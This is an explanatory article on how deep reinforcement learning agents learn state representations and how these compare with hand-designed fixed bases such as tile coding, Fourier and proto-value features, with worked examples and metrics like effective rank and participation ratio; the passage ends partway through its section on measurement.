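# Representations learned by deep reinforcement learning agents, and how they differ from hand-designed fixed bases

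## What is a representation in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. Raw observations are often hard to learn from. A game screen, for example, consists of thousands of pixel values, and no single pixel shows whether the player is about to win or lose. So the agent first converts the observation into another list of numbers, called a representation, and uses it to make predictions and choose actions. Each number in the list is called a feature.

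For decades, people mostly designed this conversion by hand. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers learns it during training.

### States, rewards and values

*Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) trains agents in a maze small enough to reason about by hand, a 15 by 15 grid of cells with some walls and one goal cell. The state is the agent's current situation, which here is the cell it occupies. The four actions move it one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall does nothing. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step.

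Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is 0.99 in this maze. An agent one step from the goal can expect a discounted total of 1, an agent two steps away 0.99, and an agent twenty steps away 0.99 to the power 19, or about 0.83. Without the discount, a long detour would earn as much as the shortest path.

The return is the discounted sum of future rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return when the agent starts there and follows its policy. Values therefore depend on the policy, so the value of 0.83 applies to an agent that takes the shortest route, and the same cell would have a lower value for an agent that wandered at random. Many algorithms instead estimate action values, Q(s, a), which give the expected return after taking action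 a in state s.

The maze has at most 225 cells, so an agent could keep a table with one value per cell, but tables soon become impractical as inputs grow. Wang and colleagues gave their agents the maze as a colour image of 675 numbers, and agents that play Atari video games commonly receive 28,224 numbers at a time. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), point out that there are far more possible camera images than atoms in the universe. In tasks like that, almost every state the agent meets is new, so it has to generalise, which means making useful predictions in states it was not trained on.

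### Temporal difference learning

The agent does not know the true values and has to estimate them from experience. It could wait until an episode ends, add up the rewards and adjust its estimates towards the total. Temporal difference (TD) learning adjusts them after every step. When the agent moves from state s to the next state, it computes the TD error

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(s)

where r is the reward it has just received. It then adds αδ to its estimate of V(s). The step size α is a small number that controls how far each update goes.

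Suppose all estimates in the maze start at zero and α is 0.1. On the first successful run, only the last step changes an estimate. The TD error there is 1, so the estimate for the cell beside the goal rises to 0.1. If the agent takes the same route again, the TD error for the cell before that one is 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.099, and its estimate rises to 0.0099. Each further run along this route extends the nonzero estimates back by one more cell.

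This is bootstrapping, which means that the target of each update includes the agent's own estimate of the next state's value. Sutton and Barto call it learning "a guess from a guess". With a table and a fixed policy, the estimates still converge to the true values, provided the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Bootstrapping can also speed up learning. On a small random-walk problem, Sutton and Barto found that TD estimates were consistently more accurate than estimates learned from complete returns. However, the targets are wrong at first and keep changing with the estimates, which matters a good deal once a neural network replaces the table.

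### Two algorithms: DQN and PPO

Most experiments on learned representations use one of two families of algorithm. Value-based methods learn the value of each action and usually take the action with the highest value. The standard example is the deep Q-network, or DQN. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained it on seven Atari games from screen images alone, with the same network design and settings for every game. It beat all previous methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. DQN uses Q-learning, a form of TD learning whose target is the reward plus γ times the highest action value in the next state.

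Two additions keep DQN's training stable. The first is a replay buffer, which stores the agent's experience so that the network can train on random samples of it. In the 2013 experiments, the buffer held the most recent million frames. Random sampling helps because consecutive frames are nearly identical and because the agent's current policy affects what data it collects. For example, an agent that prefers moving left will gather data mainly from the left of the screen. The second addition, from a later version, is a target network. This copy of the main network computes the bootstrapped targets, and its weights stay fixed for a set number of updates so that the targets change less often. In tests on five games that Sutton and Barto describe, each addition improved performance significantly, and using both improved it dramatically.

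Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly. The best-known is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes how each round begins with a batch of experience from the current policy. PPO then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than the agent's average in that state, and updates the policy to make good actions more probable and bad ones less probable. To limit the update, it clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability to a narrow range around 1. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2 and a good action had a probability of 0.5, raising it beyond 0.6 does not improve the objective further. Clipping removes the incentive for a large change but does not prevent one.

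PPO learns a value function alongside its policy and uses it to compute advantages, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes in its outline of the method. The quality of the features therefore matters for policy-gradient methods like PPO as well as for value-based methods.

### Where the representation sits in a network

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units. A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through an activation function. The most common activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x), so a sum of 2 stays 2 and a sum of −3 becomes 0. The kink at zero is essential because a stack of purely linear layers, however many, is equivalent to a single linear layer.

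The 2013 version of DQN, for example, takes four successive screen images as input, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Two convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns at every position in the image, feed a layer of 256 ReLU units that outputs 256 numbers. The output layer computes a value for each available action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game) as a weighted sum of those numbers. The 256 numbers are the representation, the layers that produce them are the encoder, and the output layer is the value head. A PPO agent has both a value head and a policy head, which outputs action probabilities. The two heads can share an encoder or have separate ones.

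During training, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight in the network contributed to the error. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights slightly at once, each in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody specifies what any of the 256 features should stand for.

Where the encoder ends is partly a matter of convention, since the output of any hidden layer could count as a representation. In the networks of Wang and colleagues, the value head can itself have hidden layers, and some agents have an additional head for a side task such as predicting the next state. The representation is the layer whose output goes to all the heads. This choice reflects the purpose of a representation, which is to make later learning easier. Its features should therefore be reusable for several predictions, help the agent learn from little data, and require little computation.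 Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these are desired properties, and that the meaning of the features a network learns is unknown.

### How one update reaches other states

In the 2013 DQN the last step is linear, and the linear case is simple enough to work out exactly. Write φ(s) for the list of features of state s, and w for an equally long list of weights. The value estimate is

V(s) = w·φ(s)

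where the dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A TD update at state s adds αδφ(s) to the weights, so features with large values in s see their weights change most, and features that are zero in s keep theirs. Now take some other state s′, which the agent did not visit. Its new estimate is

(w + αδφ(s))·φ(s′) = V(s′) + αδ φ(s)·φ(s′)

The value of s′ changes by αδ φ(s)·φ(s′), so the size of the change depends on the inner product of the two feature vectors. If the vectors are orthogonal, the inner product is zero and the value of s′ does not change.

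Three cells of a maze, for example, have four features each. Cell A is next to the goal, and its current value estimate is 0. The agent steps from A to the goal, so the TD error is 1. α is again 0.1.

| Cell | Features | Overlap with A | Change after the update at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | +0.2 |
| B | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | +0.1 |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The change at B can improve or worsen its estimate, depending on where B is. Suppose first that B is two steps from the goal, so its true value is 0.99, and that its estimate is still 0. The update raises the estimate to 0.1, which is closer to the true value, even though the agent has not visited B. This kind of generalisation is the reason for using features.

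Now suppose that B lies on the far side of a wall, twenty steps from the goal by the shortest route. Its true value is about 0.83, and earlier training has brought its estimate to 0.90. The same update raises the estimate to 1.00, and the error grows from 0.07 to 0.17. On the next visit to B, if the following cell's estimate is correct, the TD error is −0.17 and B's estimate drops to about 0.97. Because B shares a feature with A, this correction also lowers A's estimate, which was already too low, by about 0.02.

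The arithmetic is the same in the helpful case and the harmful one. Removing the overlap between A and B prevents the harm in the second maze, but it also removes the helpful transfer in the first. Cell C is completely separate from A, so nothing learned at A carries over to it, and the agent has to learn C's value from other experience. A table is the extreme case, where each state has its own feature and all the feature vectors are orthogonal to each other.

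With four features and two cells to fit, repeated visits would eventually correct the estimates for both A and B, so the harmful overlap slows learning but doesn't reduce final accuracy. Realistic problems have far more states than weights, and Sutton and Barto note that in this case making one state's estimate more accurate invariably makes others less accurate.

This effect is called interference. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, define it as the inner product of two gradients, where a gradient is the direction and amount by which each weight would have to change. For the output of a linear value function, the gradient is φ(s) itself, so interference is the overlap in the table. For gradients of the errors, the product also depends on the signs of the two errors. If the estimates for A and B are both too low, the product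 is positive and the interference is constructive. If A is too low and B too high, the product is negative and the interference is destructive. Many papers use the word only for harmful effects. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) treats interference as a form of generalisation that leads to instability when one state's update has too much influence on others.

ReLU features are never negative, so the overlap between two states' features is never negative either. When an update to a linear head's weights raises an action's value in one state, it can therefore only raise that action's value in other states or leave it unchanged. The encoder's weights change at the same time, and that change can raise or lower the action's value there.

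### Choosing the features or learning them

There are two broad ways to obtain φ. One is to choose the features before learning starts and keep them fixed, so that only the weights w are learned. This is called a fixed basis. Tile coding, which covers the state space with overlapping grids, is a well-known example. The designer can guarantee properties in advance, such as sparsity (most features are zero in any given state) or orthogonality, and can use the formula above to calculate which states will affect each other.

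Fixed features also make learning easier to analyze mathematically. If the agent learns from each state as often as its policy visits it, linear TD learning converges, and its mean squared error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the lowest error the features allow. This guarantee is loose, since the factor is 100 when γ is 0.99, and it does not apply when the data come from a different policy. However, Wang and colleagues observe that fixed bases do not adapt to the task and are difficult to scale to inputs with many dimensions, such as images.

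Features can also be learned from data. The designer picks a network, a training objective and a range of tasks, and gradient descent learns the features, on the theory that training on a rich enough problem will produce good ones. Learned features can specialise in whatever the task requires, but they are harder to reason about than fixed ones because the feature map φ changes during training. The feature vectors of two states may barely overlap after a thousand updates and overlap heavily after a million.

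People have often combined learned representations with hand-designed features. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, learned its value function with a neural network. It played about as well as the best earlier backgammon programs when its input was an almost raw description of the board. Adding hand-designed backgammon features to the input made it substantially better than any earlier program and able to compete with human experts. Researchers can also train an encoder, freeze its weights and let a new agent learn only the head. For that agent, the learned features behave like a fixed basis, and if the head is linear, the update formula applies to them exactly.

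## What do hand-designed fixed bases look like, and what do they build in?

The designer of a fixed basis decides in advance how much the feature vectors of any two states overlap, and so how much an update in one state will change the estimate for the other. This choice is an assumption about which states are alike, and it differs a lot between the classic designs. In tile coding and radial basis functions, states are alike if their measurements are close. The Fourier basis suits a value function that varies smoothly over the whole state space. Proto-value functions depend on how the agent can move, so two cells on opposite sides of a wall can count as far apart.

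Most of these designs take a short list of numbers as input, such as the position and velocity of a car, rather than an image. The length of that list, d, limits nearly all of them.

### Tile coding

Tile coding began in robotics. *A New Approach to Manipulator Control* (Albus, 1975) proposed controlling a robot arm by looking up motor commands in a memory instead of solving equations for all the joints at once. A table with one entry for every combination of positions, velocities and forces would be far too large, so Albus let each situation activate a small set of memory cells and summed their contents to get the output. He called the system CMAC, after the cerebellum, the brain region that inspired it.

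Similar situations activate overlapping sets of cells, and Albus recognised that this could help or harm learning. He called the harm "learning interference". If two situations need different commands, repeated training on both eventually separates them, because large weights build up on the cells they do not share. For a robot arm, though, Albus could say in advance where overlap would help. Nearby situations need nearly the same command, while the right command in one situation is no guide to that in a distant one, so the overlap should be large for close inputs and shrink to zero as they move apart.

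The version now common in reinforcement learning produces this pattern with grids. Take two state variables that each run from 0 to 1, and lay a grid of 8 by 8 tiles over the resulting square. Each tile is a feature:

φᵢ(s) = 1 if s lies in tile i, and 0 otherwise

With a single grid, all states in a tile get the same value, and what the agent learns in one tile doesn't carry over to states just across the border. The designer therefore adds seven more grids, each shifted by a different fraction of a tile. Together, the eight grids (or tilings) have 8 × 64 = 512 features. Every state lies in one tile of each grid, so 8 features are 1 and the other 504 are 0.

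The overlap between two states is the number of tiles they share. Suppose s and s′ share 5 tiles. The inner product of φ(s) with itself is 8, and with φ(s′) it is 5, so an update at s changes the estimate for s′ by 5/8 as much as the estimate for s. With a step size of 1/80 and a TD error of 1, V(s) rises by 8/80, or 0.1, and V(s′) by 5/80, or 0.0625.

The number of tiles two states share depends on how close they are. Tiles are 1/8 wide and the grids sit 1/64 apart, so moving a state by 1/64 along one variable changes its tile in exactly one grid. A state 3/64 away along one variable shares 5 of its 8 tiles with the original, and a state a full tile away shares none. The agent can therefore learn differences on a scale of 1/64, although every update spreads over a wider area. A single grid with that resolution would need 64 × 64 = 4,096 tiles and would not generalise between them.

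Designers can also change the shape of the tiles. Long, thin tiles spread updates widely along one variable and narrowly along the other. But in every case, how similarly two states are treated depends on how close their input variables are. If a thin wall runs through a maze, the cells on either side of it share most of their tiles, so an update on one side also changes the estimates on the other.

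Tile coding owes much of its reputation to experiments in Sutton's *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1996). Boyan and Moore had published several cases in which dynamic programming, a relative of TD learning that uses a model of the environment, failed on simple control tasks once they replaced the table with an approximation. Sutton got good results on the same tasks with tile coding. Five grids of 5 by 5 tiles were enough for puddle world, where the agent crosses a square and is penalized for entering puddles. Ten grids of 9 by 9 were enough for mountain car, where a car with a weak engine must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other.

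Sutton listed the local features among the most important differences between his work and Boyan and Moore's. But his agents also learned online, from whatever states they met, while Boyan and Moore had worked offline with a fixed set of states. Because both things changed at once, we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the features.

### Why designers wanted sparse and local features

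Sparse features take little computation. With tile coding, the agent finds the 8 active tiles, adds up their weights, and ignores the other 504 tiles. Sparsity also makes the features of different states likely to be orthogonal, as Wang and colleagues note. Sutton's largest task, a simulated two-link robot called Acrobot that swings itself up, used 18,648 tiles, of which 48 were active at a time. Two states that each activated 48 of those tiles at random would share 0.12 tiles on average, compared with about 4,662 if each activated half of the tiles at random.

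Albus made the same argument against the perceptron, an early neural network. Any input to a perceptron activates a large percentage of its cells, so almost any two inputs activate many of the same cells. In CMAC, at most one percent of the cells are active at once. Albus took the idea from a theory of the cerebellum in which any one input activates less than one percent of the relevant cells.

Sparse, orthogonal features also need to be local to generalise usefully. A random code, in which each state activates its own random handful of features, would be sparse and orthogonal but would barely generalise, and the little overlap that remained would link unrelated states. With local features, the overlap is between neighbouring states, which helps when the control problem is smooth.

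### Radial basis functions and Kanerva coding

Radial basis functions replace the hard edges of tiles with a smooth fall-off. The designer spreads a set of centres over the state space, and each feature measures how close the state is to its centre cᵢ:

φᵢ(s) = exp(−‖s − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖s − cᵢ‖ is the straight-line distance and σ sets the width of the bump. With σ = 0.1, a feature is 1 at its centre, about 0.61 at a distance of 0.1 and about 0.01 at a distance of 0.3. The designer again assumes that close states are alike, but now the similarity fades gradually and equally in all directions. The value function is also smooth. The features are never exactly zero, so the agent has to compute all of them unless the designer cuts off the tails. Sutton expected radial basis functions to learn about as well as tile coding, and he valued tile coding mainly because it is faster to compute.

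Kanerva coding avoids covering the space at all. The designer picks a set of prototype states, often at random, and a feature is 1 if the current state is close enough to its prototype:

φᵢ(s) = 1 if distance(s, pᵢ) ≤ θ, and 0 otherwise

For states made of bits, the distance between a state and a prototype is the number of bits that differ. Suppose a state has 100 bits and the threshold θ is 40. A random prototype differs from any given state in about 50 bits, and the chance that it differs in 40 or fewer is about 2.8 percent. With 2,000 random prototypes, about 57 features are active for a typical state.

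The designer chooses the number of prototypes, which does not have to grow with the number of bits. But every bit counts equally toward the distance, so if only 3 of the 100 bits matter to the task, the other 97 largely determine which states look alike.

### The Fourier basis

Mathematicians have long approximated functions by adding up waves of different frequencies, but reinforcement learning researchers rarely used the method before Konidaris, Osentoski and Thomas (2011), in *Value Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning Using the Fourier Basis*, gave it a simple form. First scale every state variable to run from 0 to 1. Each feature is then a cosine wave:

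φᵢ(s) = cos(π cⁱ·s)

The vector cⁱ holds one whole number between 0 and n for each variable, where n is the order of the basis. With two variables, c = (0, 0) gives a constant feature. The vector (1, 0) gives a feature that falls from 1 to −1 as the first variable rises and ignores the second, and (0, 3) gives a faster wave along the second variable only. The vector (1, 1) gives a feature that depends on both variables. A full Fourier series would also contain sine waves. Konidaris and colleagues drop them by letting the range from 0 to 1 cover only half a period, and the cosines can still fit any reasonably well-behaved function on that range.

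This basis builds in a preference for smooth functions. A low-order basis has no fast waves, so it can't produce a sharp jump. Konidaris and colleagues strengthen the preference by dividing the step size of each feature by the length of its vector c. The agent then learns the weights of the slow waves fastest, so it fits the general shape of the value function first and uses the fast waves to fill in detail later.

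Wang and colleagues list the Fourier basis alongside tile coding among designs with orthogonal or decorrelated features, but "orthogonal" can describe either two features or the feature vectors of two states. With one state variable, any two Fourier features are orthogonal in that their product averages to zero over the variable's range, so no feature duplicates another. Preventing interference between two states requires their feature vectors to be orthogonal, which the Fourier basis does not ensure. Nearly every Fourier feature is nonzero in nearly every state, so an update anywhere changes values almost everywhere.

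With a Fourier basis, an update that raises the value of one state can lower the value of another. At order 3 with one variable, the feature vector for state 0 has an inner product of 4 with itself and about −0.31 with the vector for state 0.4. If all features use the same step size, raising the value at 0 lowers the value at 0.4 by about 8 percent of that amount. This cannot happen with tile coding, because the inner product of two tile-coded feature vectors is never negative.

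### Proto-value functions

The designs so far can account for a wall only if the designer builds it in. *Proto-value Functions* (Mahadevan and Maggioni, 2007) fixed this by measuring closeness along the paths an agent can take. The agent first explores, for example by moving at random. The method then builds a graph with one node per state and a link between any two states the agent moved between directly. Two cells separated by a wall have no link, however close they are on the map.

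Two matrices describe the graph. W has a 1 for each linked pair of states and 0 elsewhere. D has the number of links of each state on its diagonal. The graph Laplacian is their difference:

L = D − W

Now take any function f that assigns a number to each state. Multiplying it by L gives, for each state i, the sum of f(i) − f(j) over its neighbours j. If f is the same everywhere, the result is zero. An eigenvector of L is a function that L merely rescales, so that Lf = λf, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. A short calculation shows what λ measures. For any f,

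f·Lf = sum over all links of (f(i) − f(j))²

If f is an eigenvector of length 1, the left side equals λ. The eigenvalue is therefore the total squared change of f across the links, which measures how rough f is. Sorting the eigenvectors by increasing eigenvalue puts the smoothest functions first.

Three cells in a row, with links between neighbours, show the pattern:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Shape |
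|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | constant |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1 | steady slope |
| (1, −2, 1) | 3 | zigzag |

For the zigzag, the squared changes are 9 and 9. Their sum, 18, divided by the vector's squared length, 6, is 3. A state's representation consists of its entries in the k smoothest eigenvectors, which Mahadevan and Maggioni call proto-value functions.

They give a reason to keep the smooth ones. For a fixed policy, the values of all states are

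V = R + γPR + γ²P²R + …

where R lists the expected immediate reward in each state and P holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. (Without R, the series counts discounted future visits to each state, which is the successor representation.) Suppose the agent walks at random on the graph. Any reward function R is a sum of eigenvectors of P, and the series multiplies the part with eigenvalue μ by 1/(1 − γμ). With γ = 0.99, that factor is 100 for μ = 1, about 9 for μ = 0.9 and only 1 for μ = 0. The eigenvectors with μ close to 1 are, up to a rescaling, the smooth eigenvectors of a normalised version of L. Long-run values therefore consist mostly of smooth parts, even if the rewards themselves do not.

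This argument has gaps. An agent that has learned its task no longer walks at random, so the graph is only a proxy for its real transitions. The smooth features can also fail to represent any of the reward. Mahadevan and Maggioni cite an example by Petrik in which the reward is orthogonal to the first k eigenvectors and the method does badly, though they call the example somewhat pathological.

The main example is a 10 by 10 grid with 57 open cells that form two rooms joined by one doorway. The second-smoothest eigenvector is negative throughout one room and positive throughout the other, so the features reflect the wall even though no one encoded it by hand. With about 20 eigenvectors per action, the agent behaved close to optimally, and with 25 it performed about as well as with a table.

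Polynomials and radial basis functions did much worse, but this comparison is weak evidence. For those two bases, Mahadevan and Maggioni used each cell's number, from 1 to 100, as the input instead of its row and column. On a grid ten cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it have numbers ten apart, so the input did not preserve even ordinary distance between cells.

Proto-value functions are fixed in a looser sense than tile coding. A tile-coding formula gives the features of every state before the agent has taken a step. Proto-value functions are computed from data, so the procedure is fixed but the features differ from one maze to another. Once the features are computed, the agent learns only the weights, although the designer can repeat the whole cycle with new data. The method doesn't use rewards to build the graph, so the agent can keep its features if the goal moves but the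 walls don't.

### How the bases compared on small control tasks

Konidaris and colleagues tested their Fourier basis against the others in 2011. All agents used the same learning algorithm, a TD method for action values, and the bases had the same number of features within each test.

| Task | State variables | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 4 | 256, 1,296 or 4,096 | Fourier best at every size |
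| Discontinuous Room | 2 | 36 or 64 | Fourier ahead of proto-value functions |
| Mountain car | 2 | 16 or 36 | Fourier best at 16; at 36, slower at first but better in the end |

On Acrobot, agents using the Fourier basis learned faster at the start than agents using polynomials and ended with a better policy than agents using radial basis functions. They only slightly outperformed agents using proto-value functions, and Konidaris and colleagues say they could have tuned the proto-value functions better. They left proto-value functions out of the largest test because these required too much computation. On mountain car, the polynomial agents failed to learn at all.

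In the Discontinuous Room, agents using the Fourier basis collected more reward than those using proto-value functions, although the proto-value functions produced the more accurate value function. A wall blocks the direct path to the target, so values jump from one side of the wall to the other. This should have suited proto-value functions, especially since Konidaris and colleagues supplied a perfect map of the possible moves. The proto-value functions captured the jump cleanly, while the Fourier version was noisy near the wall. The Fourier agents seem to have learned to keep away from the wall, where their estimates were bad. An agent only needs its values to rank the actions correctly in the states it visits, so a better fit overall doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

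These results suggest that local features are not always best. In the first few episodes, an update that affects distant states can help more than one that avoids interference, and Konidaris and colleagues link the slow start of radial basis functions to the small region each one covers. However, the test left out tile coding, which they call one of the most common choices, and no task had more than four variables. They also report that the Fourier basis has trouble with flat regions, and that at high orders it can produce false ripples around a sudden jump in value. They still recommend trying the Fourier basis first on a new problem.

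### The growth of features with dimension

A full Fourier basis has one feature for every possible vector c. Each of the d entries can take n + 1 values, so there are (n + 1)^d features. At order 3, that is 16 features for two variables, 256 for four, and more than a million for ten.

Images have too many variables for this basis to be usable. An Atari input has 28,224 numbers, so even order 1, the lowest order that is any use, would give 2^28,224 features, a number with 8,497 digits. Grids of tiles and evenly spaced radial basis functions grow in the same way, since k divisions of each of d variables give k^d tiles or centres.

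The obvious remedy is to treat the variables separately. A Fourier basis in which each feature depends on only one variable has dn + 1 features, which for the Atari input at order 1 is a manageable 28,225. *Two Geometric Input Transformation Methods for Fast Online Reinforcement Learning* (Ghiassian, Yu and colleagues, 2018) explains the drawbacks for tile coding with a linear value function. The value becomes a sum of separate functions, one per variable, so it can't express that a high speed is good at one angle and bad at another. Generalisation also stops being local. If a maze has one set of tiles for rows and another for columns, an update in one cell changes every cell in its row and its column. Allowing pairs of pixels to interact would help, but at order 1 that adds about 398 million features to the Fourier basis, and many useful facts about a game screen involve more than two pixels.

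As a compromise, Sutton's Acrobot agent covered all four variables in only 12 of its 48 grids. Another 12 covered three variables each, 12 covered two and 12 covered one. With six divisions per variable, this came to 18,648 tiles, compared with 62,208 if all 48 grids had covered all four variables.

Sutton also describes hashing, which randomly assigns a very large set of tiles to a much smaller set of weights. Some unrelated tiles then share a weight, but this often does little harm because the agent needs high resolution in only a small part of the state space.

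Hashing solves the memory problem, but not the worse problem of generalizing between similar images. If a designer tiled all 28,224 pixel values jointly and hashed the result, two images would share a tile only if every pixel fell into the same interval in both. Changing one pixel from black to white would leave the images with no tile in common, so apart from accidental collisions, nothing the agent learned about the first would carry over to the second. Local features assume that nearby inputs are similar states, but closeness in pixel values is a poor guide to which states are alike. Fixed features for Atari games therefore start from patterns such as colours and their relative positions.

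The size of proto-value functions grows with the number of states instead of the number of variables, which is no easier to handle. Computing the eigenvectors directly for a million states takes a huge amount of computation. Mahadevan and Maggioni avoided this in one task of that size, in which a team of agents tries to get past blockers to the top row of a grid, by computing eigenvectors for each agent's own 100 cells and multiplying them together. The resulting agents learned more slowly than agents with radial basis functions but ended up with a substantially better policy. This shortcut requires a state space that splits into parts in this way. *The Laplacian in RL*, a later paper, instead approximates the eigenvectors by optimising an objective on small batches of experience, which also works when the input is not a simple list of states.

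### The lack of adaptation

Even with few variables, the designer of a fixed basis has to guess where the agent will need fine resolution. A uniform grid has the same resolution near the goal, where a small error may change the best action, as in a corner the agent never visits. If the tiles are too wide to separate two states that need different actions, more training will not help. Tiles that are too narrow force the agent to learn almost every state from scratch.

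Sherstov and Stone (2005) write in *Function Approximation via Tile Coding* that tile coding strikes an "empirically successful balance" between representational power and other demands, such as the amount of computation required, but their paper is about automating the choice of its parameters. Proto-value functions adapt to the layout of the environment but ignore the reward, so they represent a room the agent has no reason to enter in as much detail as the room with the goal.

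## How can a learned representation be measured?

Researchers measure a learned representation by running the network on a sample of states, recording the features in a matrix, Φ, with one row per state and one column per feature, and computing statistics from it. They need a sample because the features depend on thousands of learned weights, and reading those weights reveals very little. With a tile coder, the designer can calculate from a formula how much any two states overlap. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 transitions from an agent that moved randomly through their maze, so that the sample would cover all of it. A sample from a trained agent would consist mostly of cells on the way to the goal, and the same network could score quite differently on it.

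### Sparsity, orthogonality and dimension

Sparsity is the share of zeros in Φ. Orthogonality is based on cosine similarity, the inner product of two feature vectors divided by the product of their lengths. This is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Wang and colleagues average its absolute value over all pairs of different states and subtract the result from 1:

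orthogonality = 1 − average of |φ(s)·φ(s′)| / (‖φ(s)‖ ‖φ(s′)‖)

With tiles and ReLU units, a pair of states counts as fully orthogonal only if no feature is active in both.

Neither number shows how many independent directions the features occupy. If 512 features all rise and fall together, they are worth no more than one. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the effective rank. The singular values of Φ, written σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, describe how far the feature vectors extend along a series of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

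(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

where d is the number of features. The participation ratio (PR) does a similar job without a cut-off. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count of directions:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the square of σᵢ. Five equally strong directions give a PR of 5, and adding a sixth, very weak one hardly changes it. For a small example, you can compute the PR without finding the singular values. The numerator is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature vectors, with that total then squared. The denominator is the sum of the squared inner products between the feature vectors of all pairs of states, counting each pair in both orders and each state with itself.

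Two grids of two tiles each can cover a corridor of three cells, A, B and C. The first grid separates A from B and C, and the second separates A and B from C. The table compares this tile code with a dense representation and a representation with two dead units.

| | Tile-coded | Dense | Two dead units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 0, 0) |
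| C | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Sparsity | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Orthogonality | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Effective rank | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| PR | 2.25 | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| PR after centring | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |

In the tile code, 6 of the 12 entries are zero. The cosine similarity is 1/2 for A and B, 1/2 for B and C, and 0 for A and C. The average is 1/3, so orthogonality is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The three vectors each have a squared length of 2, so the numerator of the PR is (2 + 2 + 2)² = 36. The denominator sums 4 for each of the three cells paired with itself and 1 for each of the four ordered pairs of different cells that share a tile, for a total of 16. The PR is therefore 36/16 = 2.25.

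In the dense code, every squared length is 7 and every inner product between different cells is 6, so their cosine similarities are all 6/7. The PR is 21² / (3 × 49 + 6 × 36) = 441/363, or 1.21. With a linear head, an update at A would change the value of B by 6/7 as much as the value of A, compared with 1/2 under the tile code. The effective rank does not reflect this difference because its 99 percent threshold counts even fairly weak directions.

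The third column has the same sparsity as the tile code and the worst orthogonality of the three. Its zeros come from units that output zero in every cell, while each tile-code feature is active in at least one. Wang and colleagues mention the usual condition that no feature be dead, but their formula does not enforce it, so a sparsity score needs a check for columns of Φ that contain only zeros.

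The last row shows how much the result can depend on centring, a routine preprocessing step that subtracts each feature's average over the sample before anything else is computed. In the dense code, most of each vector's length is common to all three cells. Removing that common part raises the PR to 2, the highest possible for three centred points, and puts the dense code above the tile code. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures the variety of language models' answers, also notes that the mean direction dominates when the data are not centred. Uncentred values are the relevant ones for interference, since an update spreads according to the raw inner products, while centred values measure how many independent ways the features vary.

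The number of sampled states matters too. Chun and colleagues show that a participation ratio from a small sample is too low. When P states and Q units are drawn from much larger populations, then approximately

1/PR(measured) = 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

A researcher who records every unit in a layer can drop the term for Q. If that layer's true PR is 100, a sample of 100 states will give about 50, and a sample of 1,000 will give about 91. The result also depends on the kind of states sampled. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tracks a related gradient-based rank while agents move between small and large rooms. Each method's rank alternated with room size, because an agent that wanders at random sees less varied views in the larger room.

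*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) found that a high effective rank does not reliably indicate a good agent. Its agents learned from fixed datasets of Atari play. In experiments with one algorithm and a few learning rates, agents with higher rank performed better, but this relationship disappeared and almost reversed when the experiments included more models and many more settings. Some changes, such as a different activation function, raised the rank without improving the agent. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) reports a similar inconsistency in networks that learn a series of image tasks, where effective rank ordered the training methods by performance on one benchmark but not on another.

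### Measures based on values and transitions

Sparsity and rank ignore what the agent uses its features for. Three of Wang and colleagues' six properties take that into account.

Complexity reduction measures how much of the work the encoder has already done for the value head. If two states have very different values but nearly identical features, the head has to compute a steep function, which is hard to learn. For each pair of states, Wang and colleagues divide the difference in value by the distance between the feature vectors, and call the average of these slopes L. Then

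complexity reduction = 1 − L / L_max

where L_max is the largest L among all the representations in the comparison. A network with L = 2 scores 0.5 if the worst one has L = 4, and 0.9 if the worst has L = 20, so scores from different studies are not comparable. The score also depends on scale. Multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing the head's first weights by 10 leaves all values unchanged but cuts L to a tenth.

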